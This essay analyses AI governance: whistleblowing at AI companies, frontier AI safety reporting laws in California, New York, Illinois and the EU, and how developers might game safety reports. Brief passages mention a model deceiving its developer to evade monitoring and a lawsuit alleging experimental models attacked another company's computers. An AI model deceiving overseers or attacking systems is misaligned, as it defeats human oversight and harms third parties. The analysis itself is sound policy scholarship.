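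Employers can more easily ignore objections to a tool's risks than objections to its quality. If a salesperson says the assistant gives poor answers about heart valves, the employer can check the claim in an afternoon and would suffer most of the harm from ignoring it. If an engineer says the assistant might leak patients' records, much of the harm would fall on other people, and the leak may never happen, so ignoring the engineer can look like good judgement for years.

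Workers sometimes exaggerate AI's risks when they have other reasons for objecting to it. GCheck, which runs background checks on job applicants, surveyed 1,500 full-time American workers in April 2026. According to its *Automation Anxiety Report*, 45 percent had overstated their concerns about AI's risks, and 53 percent preferred to work without AI. A manager who has heard several exaggerated security warnings from people worried about their jobs may well discount a real one.

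Some objections would also reveal that the person making them had broken the rules. An employee who knows that the approved assistant is worse than a rival product has often learned this by using the rival without permission. Fortune (2026) reports that 78 percent of executives want to discipline employees for such use, and that 34 percent of workers don't know which tools their employer has approved.

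All four companies behind these surveys sell something to employers, and worrying results are good publicity for them. The survey questions also measure different things, so the percentages cannot be combined to estimate how common hidden doubt is.

Accounts from civil servants are scarcer. Village cadres in Hubei told Zhan and colleagues about estimates that higher officials mistook for measurements, but the researchers disguised the township's name. The Agriculture Department official who called human oversight of AI "untenable" spoke openly, though the complaint was about staffing, not the AI itself. Neither account shows how many colleagues agreed.

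### The exit agreements at OpenAI

At companies that develop AI, the objections that matter most to outsiders concern risk. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Vox reported that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned (quoted in Willison, 2024). For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

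Employers normally lose most of their power over people who leave. These terms preserved that power over the people who otherwise had the least reason to stay silent. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders also could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed a promise not to make any.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign the company's non-disparagement terms. OpenAI backed down once the press covered the story. Within about a week, it had released most former employees from the terms and promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former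 Employees* quotes a reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the company had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. His claim that OpenAI never took back equity does little to show that the terms were harmless, because a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out.

Anthropic had used milder terms. McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance deals and was now changing that practice. People who had signed were free to say that they had, though Anthropic would still honour agreements that bound both sides.

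In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal acts, were of little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Companies have since improved their internal rules, at least on paper. When campaigners published *Call on AI Companies* in 2025, five of the six companies they targeted had not published their whistleblowing policies. The Information reports that one company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, called the new policy the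 most comprehensive among frontier companies. The Initiative had criticised the earlier version and advised OpenAI on it. One weakness of that version, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, was that complaints went to the same lawyers who would defend the company against them.

Four companies also told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that they protect people who report concerns in good faith, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling is a reason to be cautious about such answers, since a company can have a good written policy and still have a manager who punishes someone for using it.

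### Who California's law covers

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires frontier AI developers to publish and report on how they handle severe risks, and it restricts what they can do to employees who raise concerns. The law gives the strongest protection to a *covered employee*, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model.

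| Who | Protection for reporting a violation of the law | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employees | Yes | Yes |
| Other employees | Yes | No |
| Contractors | Generally no | Generally no |

Under SB 53, a danger counts as catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to one person.

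Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director accused in the report. This is close to the direct channel in the calculation above, and the monthly updates address the belief that nobody is listening. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that if few employees can use the channel, a company could probably work out who wrote a report, and the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

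If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Fines offer much weaker protection, since the state can impose up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with $1 million for breaking the law's reporting rules.

Some descriptions make the law sound broader than it is. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the law stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to bar employees from speaking publicly. The law's text protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention the press.

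Critics object most to how the coverage shrank. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts protected any employee, contractor or board member, and that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced this with the narrow definition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the amended bill that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Several early supporters later said they regretted the change. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to say who had been involved.

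The investigation overstates two points. It says the law protects employees only after harm has occurred or if they correctly predict a catastrophe, but the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists. Employees outside safety roles are also still protected when they report a violation, which now includes a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own safety framework. Although some revisions narrowed the bill, lowering the threshold from 100 deaths broadened it.

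Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He told the Public Press that broader coverage would let more people use the protections unfairly against companies, which had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. But the law protects reports to officials, who can keep trade secrets confidential, so his argument is stronger against protecting leaks to the press than against covering more staff.

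### The federal proposal and the first cases

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would protect an employee who reported a fear that a model would help a poisoner kill 20 people, even without proof that the company had broken a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

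In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own protections. Sayidali and colleagues, including AIWI founder Karl Koch, support Grassley's approach and thought in August that the defence bill gave it the best chance of a vote.

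Nobody outside government can yet say how often employees have used California's new channels, because the employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Attorney General's first anonymised summary is not due before January 2027.

Two former employees of AI companies publicly dispute why they were fired. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about the safety of its Grok chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was to present his findings to the company's leaders, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so his case tests older state law. In January 2026,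 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right in either case, and neither can employees deciding whether to speak up.

### Are AI researchers harder to silence?

Several companies compete for skilled AI researchers, so those who fall out with one employer can go to another, whereas a Soviet factory director who fell out with the ministry had no other employer to go to. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, according to The American Bazaar. The Public Press found that the AI employees who signed the 2024 letter or testified to Congress have continued their careers. Kokotajlo's refusal, together with a week of press coverage, ended terms that had bound a whole company's former staff, which a Chinese township official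 probably could not have done.

This is a good argument that punishment works less well at AI companies, but it is weaker for people who are less sought after. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, said she had been terrified of never getting another job in technology. Employees who exposed Meta's conduct on other matters faced years of unemployment. Contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry, have less bargaining power and less legal protection. The careers of well-known critics are also little evidence of what would have happened to colleagues who decided that the risk was too great.

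Mobility doesn't remove the other two causes of silence. A researcher who thinks complaints are useless can take a job elsewhere, and the company never hears the criticism. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described this as a trade-off between "exit" and "voice". Equity also gives researchers a much larger stake in their employer's reported success than a bonus gave a factory director, even if nobody threatens to take the equity away.

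Researchers can warn about the whole industry in an open letter without revealing a secret. But a regulator checking whether a company skipped a test it had promised to run needs a fact that perhaps half a dozen people know, and their employer could easily guess who passed it on.

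## What the research predicts for reports under AI safety laws

California has required the largest AI developers to report on severe risks since January 2026. New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and the European Union's rules have applied since August 2025. Results are only starting to appear, but research on Soviet plans, Chinese cadres and English hospitals suggests which reports will be reliable.

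### What each law requires

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most duties fall on *large* developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

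California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from the company's own use of its models. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results.

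Other reports go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report *critical safety incidents*, which the law defines narrowly. Harm from a catastrophic risk always counts, but theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

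| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
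| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ordinary deadlines start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts its 72 hours as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company in New York that saw suspicious logs on Monday could not gain time by waiting until Friday to decide whether they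 showed an incident.

New York also requires more detail than California. Its framework has to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, while California's has to describe how the developer "approaches" it. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

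The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. The engrossed bill, an earlier version on the General Assembly's website, set the same fines as New York.

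The EU's AI Act binds providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a detailed way to comply. The code is voluntary, and providers can demonstrate compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their complete framework within five business days of confirming it. They also submit a report on each model before release, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

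Fines under the EU AI Act can be much larger than California's. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

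### What outsiders can see

The table shows who can tell whether a developer has filed a document and who can tell whether the document is true.

| Duty | Who can see that the developer did it | Who can tell whether it is true and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anyone | Mostly the developer |
| Publish a report with each new model | Anyone | Outsiders in part, by testing the released model |
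| Publish changes to the framework | Anyone | Only the developer knows of unannounced changes in practice |
| Summarise risks from internal use | The authority | The developer |
| Report incidents on time | The authority, for reports that arrive | The developer, unless others notice the harm |
| Follow the framework | Mostly the developer; an auditor in Illinois from 2028 | The same |

The public gets more information under the American state laws than in Europe, but the authorities get less. American developers must publish their frameworks but may redact them to protect trade secrets or security if they describe and justify each kind of redaction and keep the full text for five years. In Europe the AI Office receives everything, but the public may see little of it. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which follows the European code closely, provides for publishing summaries only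 "as necessary".

State officials will publish anonymised totals of the incidents they review, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The totals will show how many reports arrived, but not which companies sent them or which sent none.

### How companies come to define the law

The leading theory of how companies respond to vague laws comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it or explaining how employers could prove they had not discriminated. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from company to company as the proper way to comply.

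Edelman called the result *symbolic compliance* when such structures made an organisation look lawful without necessarily changing how it treated people. This resembles Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, but Edelman added that the authorities then adopt the companies' idea of compliance. Judges saw the same procedures at every respectable employer and began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, so the companies had helped set the standard by which courts judged them.

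Edelman and colleagues tested this in 2011 on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer fairness from the existence of such structures without examining whether they worked. Two Supreme Court decisions in 1998 made part of this reasoning explicit. They let an employer defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had taken reasonable care, for example with a complaint procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it. Employees who kept quiet because they expected retaliation could therefore weaken their own cases.

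The research covers only disputes that reached a written opinion, and some of the procedures surely helped people. The theory also doesn't require bad faith, since a personnel manager can sincerely believe in a complaint procedure that nobody dares to use.

AI safety laws have already taken the first steps that Edelman described. The California legislature found that major developers had "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The law then made frameworks compulsory and required developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Only a few companies build the models the law covers, so the consensus is largely theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have welcomed outside scrutiny, or expected the law to require little beyond what they already did.

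The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, according to its *Safety & Security Chapter*. Company practice was still an obvious reference point. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects relevant passages from companies' public documents for each measure in the third draft. A code that requires what the best companies already do can stop them from backsliding and make the others improve, but the best companies would have to do little more than they do now.

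It is not yet known whether authorities will defer to the companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that EU regulators will assume that a company that follows the code complies with the AI Act. But under the code's own statement of objectives, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office can also get access to a model and test it, which judges in discrimination cases could not do with a workplace. One sign of deference would be the office closing inquiries after checking only that a framework existed and covered the right headings.

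### Similarities to plans and cadre targets

Like a Soviet factory, a frontier developer reports on its own performance, has a large say in the standard it must meet, and answers to an authority with limited means of checking its reports.

The closest parallel to letting AI developers write their own standards is the Soviet reform of 1971, which let enterprises choose their own targets and promised a larger bonus for harder ones. Under American AI safety laws, a developer that promises ten tests instead of five gets no reward from the state and can be fined for missing any of them. Customers, recruits and investors might reward the more careful company, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably.

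The differences matter at least as much. In China, thousands of township leaders compete for promotion, while only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they don't get promoted for good safety reports. An authority that supervises so few companies can get to know each of them. Rivals, journalists and independent researchers can also test a released model and publish what they find, whereas Soviet buyers usually kept quiet about missing steel.

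Another difference is that Soviet managers overstated output, while AI developers usually gain by understating risk. Understated risk is harder to detect, because customers notice when a factory's goods don't arrive, but omitting a dangerous test result leaves no such sign unless the danger comes true. American agencies that omit AI systems from their inventories, or argue that a system is not high-impact, are therefore a better comparison than factories. Not all developers gain by understating risk, since a company that sells cybersecurity tools may want its model to sound formidable.

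The six predictions below are inferences from research on other institutions, not findings about AI developers. Because there are so few developers, most of the evidence will come from comparing documents and studying individual cases.

### Prediction 1: Developers meet visible, dated duties more fully than hidden ones

The public can see whether a company has published a framework, but only a few employees know if it skipped a test. Research on counted and uncounted tasks therefore predicts that companies will shift effort from testing to publishing the framework.

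Suppose a safety team has 1,000 working hours before a release. The tests promised in its framework need 800 hours and the published documents need 400. Missing documents would bring bad press and perhaps a fine on the day of release, so the team spends 400 hours on them and has 600 left for testing. It skips a quarter of the promised testing, but the public record looks complete.

Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors could refute this prediction by finding that developers carry out promised tests and security measures about as reliably as they publish documents. The European code could provide an earlier test, because it calls for companies to assess their adherence to their frameworks at least once a year, including every departure and the reasons for it. Long, specific lists of departures would suggest that companies take the hidden duties seriously. A lack of evidence about hidden duties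 wouldn't confirm the prediction, since outsiders would see none whether or not companies performed them.

### Prediction 2: Commitments grow vaguer once they bind

Before 2026, a developer in California that broke a published promise risked embarrassment. Under SB 53 it also risks a fine, because failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. The simplest protection is to promise less, or to do so less precisely. If a company commits to testing a model "at appropriate intervals" instead of "every four weeks", it would be hard to prove that it had broken the commitment.

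If a framework contains ten precise promises, and the company has a 5 percent chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A careful lawyer would want fewer precise promises even if the company intended to keep them all.

To test this, researchers could compare each company's frameworks from before and after the law applied, counting the promises that contain a number, a date, a named test or a definite consequence. The prediction fails if the count on comparable topics holds steady or rises. Total length would be a poor measure, because the ten compulsory topics could make a framework longer even as its promises became vaguer. Companies might also drop a precise threshold because they had learned it was a bad one, so researchers should also read the published justifications for changes. New York's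 demand for detail favors more precise promises, and its office can write rules that require more detail.

### Prediction 3: Test results gather on the safe side of thresholds

Soviet reports clustered at 100 percent of the plan, and English ambulance response times clustered at eight minutes. An AI safety framework creates a similar threshold when it requires costly safeguards or a delay for any model that scores above a set level on a dangerous skill.

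A developer can keep a test score below the threshold without making up a number, because testers decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how hard to push it. Suppose a model's true score is 52, the threshold is 50, and results vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A single test then gives a result below 50 about 31 percent of the time. If the company runs three versions of the test with independent errors and relies on the lowest score, that score falls below 50 about 67 percent of the time.

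A company may also report results below a threshold honestly. It may add safeguards to models that cross the threshold, or hold them back from release, so that most published results for ordinary releases fall below it. Stronger evidence for the prediction would be many results just below the threshold and very few just above it, together with higher scores when outsiders repeat the tests. The prediction is wrong if outside testers get similar scores, or if companies often report that a model has crossed a threshold and accept the consequences.

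The European code allows another check, because signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. If a company's models still tested just below the next tier long after the estimated date, the AI Office would have a reason to repeat the tests itself.

### Prediction 4: Developers report fewer incidents than outsiders detect

A Soviet manager padded a report when the bonus exceeded the cost of hiding the gap plus the expected fine. A developer that discovers an incident faces a similar choice. Suppose that reporting it costs *R* in lost business and awkward questions. Outsiders would uncover the incident anyway with probability *p*, and the company would then pay a fine *F* and suffer further damage *D* for having hidden it. A developer that considers only the money stays silent if

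*R* > *p*(*F* + *D*).

With *R* = $20 million, *p* = 0.1 and California's maximum fine of $1 million, the company stays silent unless *D* is at least $199 million, so almost all the deterrence has to come from publicity. With a European fine of $600 million, the expected fine alone is $60 million, which is more than *R*, so the company reports.

Confidentiality probably increases reporting, although it makes the reports harder for the public to check. The states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If these protections reduce *R* to $2 million, the company in California reports once *D* reaches $19 million.

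A fair test of the prediction counts only incidents that meet the state definitions, which are so narrow that developers can lawfully leave many events unreported that would alarm outsiders. California's Office of Emergency Services could estimate the number of qualifying incidents with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If journalists and researchers find 10 qualifying incidents and the office had already received reports of 4 of them, developers seem to report about 40 percent. If the office has 12 reports in all, the estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 incidents. The true number would be higher if developers and outsiders mainly notice the same large events. The prediction fails if the office had already received reports of nearly all the incidents that outsiders found.

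Companies can also fail to report problems because they never looked for them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, European signatories must track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, which should make it harder for them to say they didn't know.

### Prediction 5: Distortion grows with commercial pressure

Soviet managers seem to have padded their reports more when plans were more demanding, and Chinese city leaders exaggerated growth more when their rivals were doing well. An AI developer faces similar pressure when a rival releases a new model, when it is raising money, or when it is losing market share. At those times, each further week of testing hurts its business more, and so does a test result that requires new safeguards.

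If the prediction is right, reports on models released soon after a rival's launch should describe shorter testing periods, leave out more of the promised content and differ more from the results of later outside tests. The prediction would be wrong if a company's reports on rushed releases were as complete and accurate as its reports on unhurried ones. Comparing different companies would be less convincing, because the most hurried company might also be the least careful.

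Competition could also improve reports, because rivals have the skill to test a company's model and a commercial reason to publish embarrassing results. But they can't test models that the company keeps for itself.

### Prediction 6: Recorded internal objections are few

Employees who doubt a risk assessment may stay silent for the usual reasons. They are afraid, they think speaking up is futile, or they share in the company's success. Managers who summarise the assessment for the public have a reason to leave out any doubts that employees do raise. The state laws require developers to summarise their assessments and the results, but not to record whether any of the assessors disagreed.

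Few recorded objections could mean that few people objected, so the prediction is about the gap between what employees think and what the documents contain. An anonymous survey of safety staff would help measure that gap. The prediction would hold if, for example, 30 percent had seriously disagreed with a release decision and the published reports mentioned no disagreement. It would fail if the survey found hardly any hidden disagreement, or if reports regularly described objections and how the company had answered them. California's first summary of whistleblower reports will help a little, but a low total could mean either that employees had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them.

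### When one body must both adopt AI and report on its safety

Some organisations face both orders to adopt AI and safety rules. A federal chief AI officer has to promote AI and also decide whether to waive safeguards on it. AI developers are in a similar position. Meta and Amazon pushed their engineers to use more AI, and the state laws require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

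One omission can make both the adoption report and the safety report look better. Suppose a manager has promised to introduce 20 AI systems this year, and 5 of them are risky enough to need two months of extra testing. If the manager labels all 5 correctly, only 15 systems are ready by December, and the reports show a missed target and 5 serious risks. If the manager labels the 5 as low-risk, the reports show 20 systems and no serious risks. Superiors who read only the totals will conclude that adoption is fast and safe.

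If an organisation gave adoption and risk assessment to different people, those pushing adoption would still want the lower label, but the assessors would gain nothing by agreeing to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of separation when one task is easy to measure and another is not. It works only if the assessors' pay and promotion don't depend on the adoption team. Assessors may also reject too many systems if they get no credit for useful ones and all the blame for accidents.

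Governments can have the same conflict when they supervise an AI industry that they also want to thrive. New York charges large developers for the running costs of its supervisory office, which protects the office from budget cuts. The payments are compulsory, so a developer cannot withhold them to punish an unwelcome finding.

### The argument that legal promises change conduct

The best argument against applying this research to AI developers is that their promises are public and enforceable. A Soviet manager lied to a ministry that shared the credit for a fulfilled plan, whereas a developer publishes its framework. The developer writes its own promises, but the state can punish it under the same law for breaking them or for making materially false or misleading statements about them. Companies with thousands of employees, careful lawyers and valuable reputations usually take such duties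 seriously. A safety team that once could only ask for more testing time can now tell its managers that skipping the test would be illegal.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind California's law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues present the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and accept that California still has to strengthen its means of assessment. One co-author has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Such moves have some importance in Edelman's theory because professionals carry ideas about proper compliance between companies and authorities. But they can also bring an authority the expertise it needs to challenge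 a company.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the European code will push developers towards measurably safer practices. This is only a forecast, because the article appeared just as the code did. The English hospitals are better evidence, because their waiting times really fell when they faced published targets with serious penalties, even though some managers cheated.

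This argument is strong for duties that outsiders can check, and for Europe, where the fines are large enough to matter to a rich company. It is weaker for hidden duties in the American states. A state can punish a skipped test only if somebody finds out, and the fine may be less than a day's revenue. Illinois's audits will help with detection, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audits check whether companies comply with the companies' own standards. An auditor could therefore truthfully approve a company that had promised very little.

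Legal penalties can also make a developer's promises vaguer while improving its conduct. Suppose a developer made 20 precise promises before the law and kept 12 of them. After the law takes effect, it deletes 6 and keeps 13 of the remaining 14. Its framework looks weaker, but it keeps one more promise than before. Whether the public is safer depends on which 6 it deleted, and companies may most want to delete the promises that could delay a release.

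## What the evidence on AI compliance reporting shows so far

Only one AI reporting law, New York City's, is old enough for outsiders to have studied both the reports and the enforcement. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain hiring algorithms to publish audits of them. The evidence on the newer AI safety laws consists of less than a year of documents, one serious incident and one lawsuit.

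### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited each year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found published audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

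The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, might have judged itself exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because an outsider cannot tell which is true. The 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but 9 percent if 200 did.

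A regulator with legal powers could find out whether employers are complying, but New York City's regulator barely tried. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring algorithms, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Applicants also had little basis for complaining, because few employers had told them that they were being assessed with software.

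The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could not confirm that all 17 were violations, but the difference suggests that an official count of breaches can be low because the search was weak.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

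Companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 got zero. A zero means that a company published no evidence of protecting its weights. It may still protect them. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so the scores measure disclosure much better than conduct.

### Prediction 1, visible duties first: some indirect support

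The first prediction was that developers would comply more fully with duties the public can see than with duties it can't. They have mostly met the most visible duty, which is to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's law, SB 53.

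The institute nevertheless concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. The institute campaigns on AI risk and may judge harshly, but readers can check the published frameworks for these gaps.

Evidence about hidden duties is scarcer and comes mainly from one side of a lawsuit. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its experimental models attacked another company's computers. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it closely monitored such experiments, but broke its own internal policies. These are still allegations about one company, but the case will fit the prediction well if a court agrees.

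A study of a much smaller company suggests that, besides visibility, it matters whether a requirement is useful to developers. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) took eight staff of an AI startup through 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. One requires AI systems to record events automatically. The developers already wanted such records to trace errors that customers reported, and they installed a tool that served both purposes. But they rated the benefits of the required technical documentation, apart from compliance, as "negligible", and thought that formal risk management mainly served auditors.

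The developers took some of this work seriously, even though the public would see none of it. The theory of counted and uncounted tasks allows for some unrewarded work. But the startup is a favourable case, because its products were not in the Act's high-risk category, so it was preparing voluntarily, and because Jarvers was also its AI governance officer.

Small companies that want to comply with the EU AI Act may get poor advice about duties that require continuing work, such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 online tools that help companies work out their obligations. Ten covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the continuing duties.

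Tao and colleagues also analysed 48 reports that eight of the tools produced for six imaginary AI systems. On average, 65 percent of the sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is appropriate because how the law applies depends on facts that a questionnaire cannot establish, but the reports often did not list the missing facts. One chatbot-based tool classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. A company could keep such an answer on file as evidence that it complies, and Tao and colleagues warn that the tools may create a false sense of compliance.

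The wider research on companies' responsible-AI work agrees with the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because much of what researchers know about whether practice matches policy comes from what practitioners chose to tell them. Deng and colleagues found that the guidelines and documents companies had adopted were often poorly suited to particular products. But of the 161 studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people closely at work and two ran controlled experiments.

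### Prediction 2, vaguer promises: mixed evidence

The second prediction was that developers would make their commitments less precise once breaking them became punishable by law. Nobody appears to have counted the precise commitments in companies' frameworks before and after the law applied, so the evidence comes from individual changes to those frameworks.

The most prominent change came in February 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first adopted in 2023. The new version tightened some promises but dropped a major one, to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse changes in this version, but praised its comparatively detailed framework and its commitment to outside audits.

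Competition seems to explain this change better than fear of fines does, since Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little if its rivals pressed ahead. The company had also put its legal commitments under SB 53 in the separate compliance framework. With two documents, a company could make ambitious promises in the voluntary one and promises that are easier to keep in the one the state enforces. That would be a subtler version of the predicted behavior, and researchers could look for it by comparing the two documents line by line.

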